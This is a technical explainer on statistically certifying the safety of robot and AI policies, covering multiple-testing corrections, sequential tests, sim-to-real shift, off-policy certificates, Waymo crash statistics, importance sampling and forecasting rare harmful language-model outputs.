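Suppose a laboratory trains 20 policies, none of which meets the criterion, and tests each one independently with δ at 5%. If each has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If one passes, the laboratory can release it with a 95% certificate, and a customer who sees only the certificate won't know that the laboratory tested 19 others.

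The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. Twenty tests with an error rate of 0.25% each have a combined error rate of at most 5%, even if their results are related. For the 95% quantile, this lengthens the zero-failure test from 59 to 117 episodes per policy. The test length grows slowly with the number of candidates, so 1,000 candidates would need only 194 episodes each. But longer zero-failure tests reject more good policies. A policy that goes over budget in 1% of episodes passes the 59-episode test 55% of the time and the 117-episode test 31% of the time.

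A similar problem arises when a tester calculates an upper bound for every policy and picks the policy with the lowest one. Vincent and colleagues imagine doing this with 100 identical policies, each tested on its own episodes. All the policies perform equally well, but the lowest bound comes from the luckiest set of episodes and is probably too low. They prove that if each of $m$ bounds holds with probability $1-\delta$, the lowest holds with probability at least $(1-\delta)^m$. Identical policies are the worst case. If the policies' costs never overlap, the best policy always has the lowest bound, and choosing it does not raise the error rate. A tester who doesn't know which case applies has to assume the worst. Giving each bound an error rate of $1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$, which is slightly more than $\delta/m$, keeps the error rate of the lowest bound to at most $\delta$.

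Vincent and colleagues tested this correction on the Shadow Hand, a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg. They prepared 20 fixed sequences of movements for an egg of standard density and friction, then ran each 30 times with eggs whose density and friction varied. For each sequence they calculated an upper bound on the 70% quantile of cost, with δ at 20%, and selected the sequence with the lowest bound. The correction here means using the fourth-highest of the 30 costs as the bound instead of the seventh-highest. They repeated the selection 500 times with fresh runs. Without the correction, the selected sequence's bound was too low in more than 20% of repetitions. With it, each bound had an error rate of about 1.1%, and the selected bound met the 20% target.

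A tester can avoid the correction by choosing a policy on one set of episodes and certifying it on another. Screening 20 policies on 30 episodes each and then testing the best one on 181 new episodes takes 781 episodes, whereas testing all 20 on 117 episodes each takes 2,340. However, if the best policy fails and the tester moves on to the second best, the second test needs its own share of δ.

The same applies to a company that retrains a policy after each failed test. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can allow an error rate of 2.5% for the first test and halve the rate for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first three zero-failure tests for the 95% quantile then need 72, 86 and 99 episodes, and each later test needs about 14 more than the one before.

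### Checking results as they arrive

A tester who keeps checking the results and stops once they are good enough also gives a bad policy extra chances to pass. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) measures this effect for an automatic system that decides whether to replace a robot's current policy with a new one. In the simulation, the new policy was no better than the old one. The system applied an ordinary statistical test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, and wrongly promoted the new policy 16.1% of the time, about three times the intended rate.

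This mistake occurred only 0.3% and 0.7% of the time with two tests designed for repeated checking. When the new policy's true success rate was eight percentage points higher, these tests led to its promotion 61% and 86% of the time, after an average of 920 and 700 episodes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated surveys with no true effect. Checking an ordinary test after every 10 respondents greatly increased false positives, while a test designed for continuous checking kept them below 5%. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks robot policies, notes that uncorrected early stopping underlies many common forms of p-hacking, the practice of analysing data until a result looks significant.

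Tests that remain valid under repeated checking use a score called an e-process. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) defines it as a nonnegative score whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis being tested is true. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the score ever reaches $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. The running score for quantiles described earlier is an e-process.

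A tester can build a similar score for the mean. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes it as a series of bets against a proposed value of the mean. To show that the mean cost is below 25, the tester can use

$$E_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t\,(25 - C_t)\big),$$

where $C_t$ is the cost of episode $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which the tester sets before seeing that cost. If the true mean is 25 or more, each factor averages at most 1, so the score reaches 20 with probability at most 5%.

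For a maximum cost of 1,000, suppose the tester always sets $\lambda_t$ to 1/1,950. An episode with no cost raises the score by 1.3%, and an episode with the maximum cost halves it. A policy that never incurs any cost passes after 236 episodes, about twice the minimum of 119 for a fixed test. Policy B, which costs 100 in 10% of episodes, passes after about 400 episodes on average, compared with 720 for the Maurer–Pontil bound. With larger bets, policies that never incur a cost would pass sooner, but a catastrophe would lower the score more.

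A tester who can set a maximum number of episodes can plan for that limit instead. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a test that compares two robot policies within such a limit and stops early if the difference is clear.

These methods correct for repeated checking but not for the number of candidates. With 20 policies, each running score has to reach 400 instead of 20. For the 95% quantile, a policy with no failures then needs 146 episodes instead of 73.

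### Pooled seeds and repeated layouts

Researchers often train several policies with different seeds, pool the test episodes and calculate one bound. As with Haroon and Fleming's pooled counts, this bound describes a policy trained with a randomly drawn seed rather than the policy someone releases.

Suppose five policies, one per seed, each run 100 test episodes. Four never go over budget, and the fifth does so 15 times. With 15 overruns in 500 episodes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the pooled exceedance probability is 4.6%, so the pool passes the 95% quantile criterion. But if someone releases the fifth policy, about 15% of its episodes will go over budget. A pool of five policies with an overall rate of 5% can include one policy with a rate as high as 25%.

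This happened in Haroon and Fleming's results for PointCircle1. The pooled limit on the exceedance probability of the filter-trained policies was 28.9%, but one of the five policies went over budget in at least half of its episodes. The limit can be correct for a randomly chosen seed but far too low for that policy.

Pooling episodes across policies may not tighten the limit on any one policy's overrun rate, even when every episode stays within budget. If five policies run 100 episodes each with no overruns, the 90% upper confidence limit on their average rate is 0.46%. But one policy could account for all of the risk, so its rate could be five times as high, or 2.3%. That policy's own 100 episodes already give the same limit.

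Certifying the training method requires treating each seed as one test. If five seeds all produce safe policies, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unsafe policies among future seeds is 45%. Reducing that limit to 5% takes 59 seeds with no failures, however many episodes each policy runs.

Repeated layouts cause a similar problem. If a tester runs 59 episodes on only six layouts, and a policy's cost depends mainly on the layout, the test contains about six independent observations. A policy that goes over budget in just over 5% of layouts would pass with probability about $0.95^6$, or 74%. The tester needs to draw a new layout for each episode, or count layouts instead of episodes.

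### The share of certificates that are wrong

δ limits how often a test issues a wrong certificate, but a large share of the certificates it issues can still be wrong if it rarely issues any.

Haroon and Fleming measured this in their method for selecting training data. The method keeps recordings with high safety scores, then checks labels on 200 randomly chosen recordings. It either certifies that at most 25% of the selected recordings are unsafe, with δ at 10%, or issues no certificate. They repeated the check on thousands of fresh random samples for each task and compared the results with the true labels.

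| Task | Certificate issued | Issued and wrong | Wrong if issued | Upper limit, δ / share issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% | 15% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | 0% | 20% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% | 30% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% | 42% |
| PointGoal2 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 100% | none |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% | none |

The method met its 10% error rate on every task. But on PointGoal2 and Ant, more than 25% of the highest-scoring recordings were still unsafe, so the method correctly issued no certificate almost every time. It issued one only when the 200 recordings happened to look unusually safe, and every certificate it issued for these two tasks was wrong.

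The last column follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{issued}) = \frac{P(\text{issued and wrong})}{P(\text{issued})} \le \frac{\delta}{P(\text{issued})}.$$

Someone with a single sample of 200 labels can't observe how often the method would issue a certificate, but can estimate it from those labels. Haroon and Fleming tested the limits that result from a cautious estimate of this rate. The limits held in all 24 cases where the method issued a certificate at least a tenth of the time, but failed in 15 of the other 16, where the estimated rate was several times too high. A more direct estimate of the probability that a certificate was wrong did worse, averaging 4% when the true figure was 43%, because it relied on the same lucky samples that had produced the certificates.

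If half of a developer's policies pass a test with δ at 5%, at most 10% of the certificates are wrong in the long run. If only 6% pass, up to 83% may be wrong. A customer deciding how much to trust a certificate therefore needs to know how many policies the developer has tested.

A certificate for training data also doesn't apply to the policy trained on that data. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the recordings in Haroon and Fleming's selection were unsafe, well within the 25% limit, but the policies trained on such selections had a mean cost of 59, almost three times the budget of 20.

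### When the real world differs from the simulator

A certificate based on simulated episodes applies to the real robot only if the simulator produces the right distribution of costs. Vincent and colleagues measure the harmful part of any difference by

$$s = \sup_x \big[F_{\text{sim}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x)\big],$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of episodes that cost at most $x$. A shift of two percentage points means that, for any cost limit, the share of episodes over it is at most two points higher in reality than in the simulator.

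For a quantile at level τ, they show that the error rate can rise to what it would be if τ were $\tau + s$. For the zero-failure test of the 95% quantile, that rate is $(0.95+s)^{59}$. With a shift of two points, for example, a policy that goes over budget in just over 5% of real episodes may do so in only 3% of simulated ones and so pass the test 17% of the time. The table shows the largest possible error rates for this test, for a longer test of the same quantile that allows four failures, and for a test of the median that allows 22.

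| Shift | 95% quantile, 59 episodes | 95% quantile, 181 episodes | Median, 59 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 1 point | 9% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 points | 17% | 37% | 6% |
| 3 points | 30% | 70% | 9% |
| 5 points | 100% | 100% | 14% |

A shift of two percentage points uses up 40% of the failures that the 95% quantile allows, but only 4% of those that the median allows. With a shift of five points, a policy that never goes over budget in the simulator can fail the 95% quantile criterion in reality, and running more simulations will not reveal the problem.

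The longer test of the 95% quantile is more sensitive to the shift than the shorter one. More episodes give a better estimate of how the policy performs in the simulator, so a policy that is safe only in the simulator is more likely to pass. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a bound's precision and its robustness.

The calculation was checked on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, by changing how much its starting position varied. The bound on the quantile was too low more often when the starting position varied more than the original simulator assumed, and less often when it varied less. The actual confidence was always at least as high as the formula predicted.

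A tester who can put a limit $s$ on the shift can account for it in the test. For a quantile, Vincent and colleagues certify level $\tau + s$ in the simulator instead of $\tau$. For the mean and CVaR, they assume an additional share $s$ of episodes has the maximum cost. With these adjustments, the table shows how many episodes are needed to certify a budget of 25 with 95% confidence when the maximum cost is 1,000 and the test result is the best possible, with no cost in any episode. It uses the counting method for the mean and CVaR.

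| Criterion | No shift | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 95% quantile | 59 | 74 | 99 | impossible |
| Mean | 119 | 199 | 598 | impossible |
| CVaR at 10% | 1,197 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

CVaR is the most sensitive measure. If the share of episodes with the maximum cost rises by one percentage point, CVaR at 10% can rise by 100, four times the budget of 25. Simulated episodes can certify a CVaR of 25 only if this increase is less than a quarter of a percentage point.

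Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing the limit on the shift from past experience, or by comparing simulated and real episodes. Even if the real costs match the simulator perfectly, the comparison takes about 3,745 real episodes to show with 95% confidence that the shift is at most two points at every cost level. That many real episodes would be enough to certify the 95% quantile without a simulator. The shift also depends on the policy, because a new policy may encounter situations the simulator models badly.

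Simulations can still be useful if the certificate relies on real episodes. For example, a tester can use a simulator to choose the size of each bet in the betting score for the mean. If the simulator is wrong, the test takes longer, but the error rate stays at or below δ.

The operator can also keep checking for violations of the 95% quantile criterion after release, by multiplying a score by 4 after each episode over budget and by $0.80/0.95$ after each episode within it. If the true rate of over-budget episodes stays at or below 5%, the score reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. If the rate is 20% from the start, the score reaches 20 after roughly 25 episodes. A long safe period makes the score very small, however, so a later change takes longer to detect. Restarting the score regularly solves this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

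### Certifying a policy from another policy's records

Sometimes a tester can't run the new policy at all and has only records from an old one. The records may still be useful if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take. The tester gives each record a weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $x$. Actions that the new policy takes more often count for more. The average of $w$ times 1 for each record over budget, and 0 for each record within it, is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's exceedance probability.

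Suppose the old policy chose a certain action 10% of the time and the new policy always chooses it. Records of that action have a weight of 10, and all others have a weight of 0. If the tester has 1,000 records, only about 100 affect the estimate. If two of those went over budget, the new policy's estimated rate of going over budget is $2 \times 10 / 1{,}000$, or 2%.

Huang and colleagues note that the estimate varies a lot when the old policy rarely took the new policy's preferred actions. The weighted shares can add up to more than 100%. One remedy is to divide by the total weight, which introduces some bias. Another is to start from a model's prediction of the costs and use the weighted records only to correct its errors. If the old policy's action probabilities are known, this estimate is unbiased even when the model is wrong, and it usually varies less.

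Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, study what one can prove about a high quantile from such records. In their main example, a policy chooses which language model answers each request, and the operator wants at least 99% of requests to stay within a budget. They find that the amount of data needed depends on whether the operator keeps full records or only the weights of the requests that stayed within budget.

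Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and one candidate policy always takes action 1 while another always takes action 2. Each record then has a weight of 2 for the candidate that takes the recorded action and 0 for the other. If the operator stores only the weights of requests within budget, a success with action 1 becomes (2, 0), a success with action 2 becomes (0, 2), and a failure with either action becomes (0, 0). Suppose four requests give the sequence (2, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0). The two failures could have come from either action, so the operator can't tell which candidate is safer. If the operator also knows that the old policy took action 1 three times and action 2 once, both failures must have come from action 1.

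Even with many records, the operator may not be able to infer an action's failures from its number of successes, because that number also depends on how often the old policy happened to choose the action. In 10,000 requests, the number of times the old policy chose action 1 has a standard deviation of 50. If action 1 fails 1% of the time, the expected number of failures is also 50, so random variation in the old policy's choices can hide them all.

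Let $u$ be the permitted share of requests over budget, and suppose the safe policy's true share is a fixed fraction of $u$, such as half. Bourigault and Bourigault prove that the number of records needed grows as $1/u$ with full records and as $1/u^2$ with reduced records, which keep only the weights of successes. Moving from the 95% to the 99% quantile takes about five times as many full records, but about 25 times as many reduced ones. No analysis of the reduced records can avoid the $1/u^2$ growth in the family of problems they study.

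The tester can fix this by keeping two more totals for each candidate: the sum of all its weights and the sum of their squares. Subtracting the corresponding sums for requests within budget gives the sums for requests over budget. The tester can then apply the Maurer–Pontil bound to the weighted failures, with the largest possible weight in place of the maximum cost, and get the same result as with full records.

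A test on RouterBench, a dataset of 36,481 prompts answered by five language models, compared the repaired and unrepaired methods on 32 candidate policies for choosing between the models. To have a 90% chance of certifying a policy at the 95% quantile, the repaired method needed about 1,900 records and the unrepaired one 26,700. With 3,640 records, the repaired method certified a policy every time, while the unrepaired one almost always fell back on a default policy whose answers scored half as well. At the 99% quantile, the repaired method needed 8,600 records, and the unrepaired one didn't reach a 90% chance with 300,000.

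The experiments don't show how many operators discard the missing totals, and some existing methods avoid the problem by using the total weight in other ways. Still, following the practical advice takes only two extra numbers per candidate and can save an operator from collecting many times as much data.

Certificates from records also have the other weaknesses described above. When Bourigault and Bourigault chose a policy and certified it on the same records without correcting for the search, they certified an unsafe policy in about 10% of simulated runs instead of the intended 5%. Splitting the records between choosing and certifying required 1.4 to 1.9 times as many records as a corrected method that used them all. Splitting is less attractive here than with fresh episodes because every candidate can use the same records. The guarantee also assumes that the requests don't change and that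 the operator fixed the number of records in advance.

These results cover one decision per request. In the Goal task, the robot makes up to 1,000 decisions per episode, and an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, a 1,000-step episode has a weight of $1.01^{1{,}000}$, or about 21,000. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate, so a tester usually has to run the new policy to learn about its tail.

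## How can failures too rare for ordinary testing be assessed?

Even a low failure rate can mean many failures once a policy is widely used. For example, a policy certified to fail in at most one episode in a thousand could still fail about a thousand times in a million episodes. The table shows what can be concluded with 95% confidence from a test with no failures, using the zero-failure rule described earlier.

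| Clean test episodes | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures allowed in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | about 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30 |
| 2,995,731 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test language models on hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas models in use answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day, which may be too many.

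Running three million episodes may be practical in a simulator. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and expected to need 77 hours to see one fall. At that speed, three million episodes would take about 87 days, or less with more computers. But the simulator would have to match reality extremely closely, because a difference of one in a million between the simulated and real failure rates would be as large as the entire permitted failure rate.

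### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Driving is the best-studied case, because deaths are rare per mile but the number of miles driven is enormous. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They treated each mile as an independent trial and applied the zero-failure rule. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

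Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a tester would need to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

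*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several estimates in the billions of miles, including one from the same 2016 report, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the required mileage grows quickly with each fatal event. Against a benchmark of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 275 million miles if it has none, 435 million if it has one, 711 million if it has three and 1.56 billion if it has ten.

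The benchmark death rate also changes over time. According to *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), the American rate was 1.37 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. When human drivers get worse, driverless cars can pass more easily. At a rate of 1.4, 214 million miles without a death would be enough.

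### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from more than 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). But they drove those miles while operating as a public taxi service, so the mileage doesn't contradict the conclusion about testing before release.

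Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The rates in the table are per million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
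| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. They were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the published figures imply three, compared with about 58 expected. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.029 crashes per million miles, about 86% below the human benchmark.

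These differences depend partly on how Waymo builds the benchmark. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) describes the method, using data from an earlier 56.7 million miles.

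The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to remove duplicate reports and judge which minor incidents a human driver would have reported. They warn that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because other companies don't publish their mileage.

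Waymo's record on deaths is still inconclusive. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It groups them with serious-injury crashes, so at most three of the crashes in the table were fatal, although that number could rise as more police reports arrive. The 95% upper limit is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none was fatal, about the same as Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, and 2.86 if all three were. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways, and Waymo advises against using national averages like this one.

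A large drop in serious crashes makes a drop in deaths likely, unless a much larger share of the remaining crashes are fatal. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it depends on the simulation being accurate and on future fatal crashes resembling past ones.

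These rates are averages of results that vary a lot. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which its page lists as a 100% reduction. But it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would average about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the human crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none.

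The averages also combine many versions of the software. If the latest version had driven 10 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.30 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about the service so far, and Waymo uses a separate safety process to approve each new version. A fault in one version can affect the entire fleet. In June 2026, a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). The average rate can stay low despite such a fault if few trips pass a closed ramp.

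Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, argues that this is unrealistic, because developers take many precautions that give some confidence before the first mile. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the higher rate falls to 1.4%. If the engineer had started at 50%, it would fall only to 11%. The conclusion therefore depends on the starting probability, which someone has to defend with other evidence.

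### Testing dangerous situations more often

Ordinary testing is slow because nearly every episode is uneventful. With importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, then weights the results to correct for this. The weights are the same kind used in the certificates from old records, but here the tester chooses the situations and runs the new policy.

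Suppose 0.1% of the layouts in a warehouse have a blocked doorway, and a robot fails in 1% of those layouts and never in any other. Its overall failure rate is $0.001 \times 0.01$, or one in 100,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary episodes has about a 90% chance of showing no failures.

1. The tester draws a layout with a blocked doorway half of the time and another layout the other half.
2. The robot runs in each layout, and the tester records whether it fails.
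3. The tester gives each failure a weight, which is the layout's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. The weight is $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ for a blocked doorway and $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$ for any other layout.
4. The tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of episodes.

Out of 10,000 episodes, about 5,000 have a blocked doorway and about 50 of those fail. The estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.002 / 10{,}000$, which gives the correct value of one in 100,000. An ordinary test would need about five million episodes to produce 50 failures, 500 times as many.

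The estimate is correct on average as long as the tester knows how common each situation is in real use and gives every situation that could cause a failure some chance of appearing. Its precision depends on whether the tester has correctly guessed which situations are dangerous. If the robot also fails in one in a million of the other layouts, its true failure rate rises by only 10%, but the saving drops from a factor of 500 to about 5. The test will probably contain none of these extra failures, so the estimate will usually be slightly too low. If one does appear, it adds 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, about 20 times the true rate.

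For the same reason, importance sampling alone can't certify a very low failure rate. The 5,000 clean episodes in other layouts show only that the failure rate there is below 0.06%. To certify a total rate near one in 100,000, the tester needs other proof that those layouts are safe.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of test episodes needed only if something is known about where the failures are. Suppose all possible situations are divided into a million groups, each with a probability of one in a million in real use. However the test situations are chosen, the groups' test probabilities must add up to 1, so at least one group has a test probability of one in a million or less. If the policy fails only in that group, a test episode is no more likely to reveal the failure than an ordinary episode.

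### Learning where a policy fails

In the warehouse example, the tester already knew that blocked doorways were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained a neural network to identify dangerous starting situations, but a good policy produces very few failures for such a network to learn from. Their humanoid trained for about 300,000 episodes and afterwards fell only once in 110,000, so collecting enough falls to train this network would have taken longer than training the policy.

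The network was trained on records of earlier versions of the policy, which failed much more often. It learned to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting situation $x$ and the stage of training. It only has to rank situations correctly by how dangerous they are, even if it gets the overall failure rate wrong.

To search for a failure, the tester draws many starting situations at random, uses the network to find the one with the highest predicted risk, and runs the policy there. The tester repeats this with new situations until the policy fails. Screening the situations is fast because running the network takes far less time than running an episode.

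The tester estimates the failure rate by importance sampling, using the predicted failure probability $f(x)$ of each situation $x$. Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from sampling each situation in proportion to its real frequency times the square root of its true failure probability. The tester draws a situation and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. If it is kept, the tester runs the policy and divides the result (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) by $\sqrt{f(x)}$. The tester then averages these values and multiplies by the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over a large number of ordinary situations.

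They tested both methods on the humanoid and on a simulated car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The search figures are medians over five policies. For the failure rate, the table shows how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Method | Simulated car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
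| Find one failure | Learned predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Learned predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median saving in finding a failure was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. For estimating the failure rate, the savings were 14-fold and 34-fold. These are smaller because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds. With the time to train the network included, finding a failure was still 27 times as fast for the car and 61 times as fast for the humanoid.

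A successful search produces a counterexample, which proves that the policy can fail but doesn't show how often. Developers can use the counterexample to find a fault or as extra training material. A search that finds no failures does little to show that none exist. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that replayed every situation in which the policy had failed during training. For one humanoid, this search found no failures because the policy had learned to handle those situations, but it could still fall in others.

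The failure-rate estimate assumes that earlier versions of the policy fail in ways related to how the final one fails. If the final policy has developed a new fault, the predictor may rate the relevant situations as safe. The estimate is then still correct on average, but most individual tests will underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using their result if they find at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it protects only against failures common enough for random testing to find.

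Even a rough estimate can help a developer choose between policies. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing produced no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The predictor soon found failures in the weaker ones, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

Searches for failures in language models have similar limits. Jones and colleagues note that a search that optimises prompts may find examples too unusual to occur in real use, or may miss a behaviour because it covers the wrong prompts.

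### Extrapolating from near failures

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, can estimate the probability of failure even if no test episode fails, as long as the tester measures how close each episode came to failing. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest values in a large sample approaches one of three types. The tester can therefore fit the appropriate type to the worst results and extrapolate to values more extreme than any observed.

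Suppose a car makes 10,000 trips, and the tester records the hardest braking each trip requires. It exceeds 4 metres per second squared on 100 trips and 5 on ten. If each extra unit continues to make such trips ten times rarer, one trip in a million will require more than 8. If the car can't brake harder than 8 and crashes whenever it needs to, the tester can estimate a crash rate of one in a million without having seen a crash.

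The estimate is very sensitive to the few worst results. If 15 trips instead of 10 had exceeded 5, which could easily happen by chance, the same calculation would give about five crashes per million trips. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* uses a more elaborate model of this type to estimate crash risk from vehicle movements in Waymo's sensor data, without waiting for crashes.

Extreme value theory relies on the assumption that severe failures are more extreme versions of mild ones. This may be true of hard braking, but it isn't true of a sensor that suddenly stops working. Policy C costs 0 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest, so a tester who had seen only zero-cost episodes would have nothing to extrapolate from. The method therefore gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, unless the tester can prove the shape of the tail some other way.

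### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Jones and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Each answer either shows a harmful behaviour or doesn't, which gives the tester little information about how close the model came. But a model may give different answers to the same query, so each query $x$ has a probability $p(x)$ of producing the behaviour. Most queries in a test may have a probability near zero, but some will have a noticeably higher one, and the tester can extrapolate from these differences.

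The method has four steps.

1. The tester measures $p(x)$ for each of $m$ test queries and converts it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
2. The tester takes the ten highest scores and, for each, the share $S$ of queries that score at least that high.
3. The tester fits a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer.
4. For $n$ future queries, the tester sets $S = 1/n$, reads off the score and converts it back to a probability.

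The straight line means that $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst 1% of test queries have a probability $p$ of at least one in a million, and the worst 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 6.1, so the forecast probability for the worst of 10,000 queries is 0.2%. For the worst of 100,000, it is 1.7%.

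In their main experiments, they used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. The researchers mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, directly from the model's output probabilities. Sampling answers would have been far slower, since a one-in-a-million answer appears only about once in a million samples.

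A simpler method, used as a baseline for the forecasts, fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

| Forecast of harmful answers | Average error, top-ten method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
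| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error for the worst query corresponds to a factor of 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because the probabilities were so small, but small probabilities matter when there are many queries. Forecasts that are too low can make a developer overconfident, and the top-ten method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

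The last row of the table is closest to the exceedance probabilities used for robots. If the model gives one answer to each of $n$ queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p(x_i)\big).$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 probability of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind for up to 500,000 queries.

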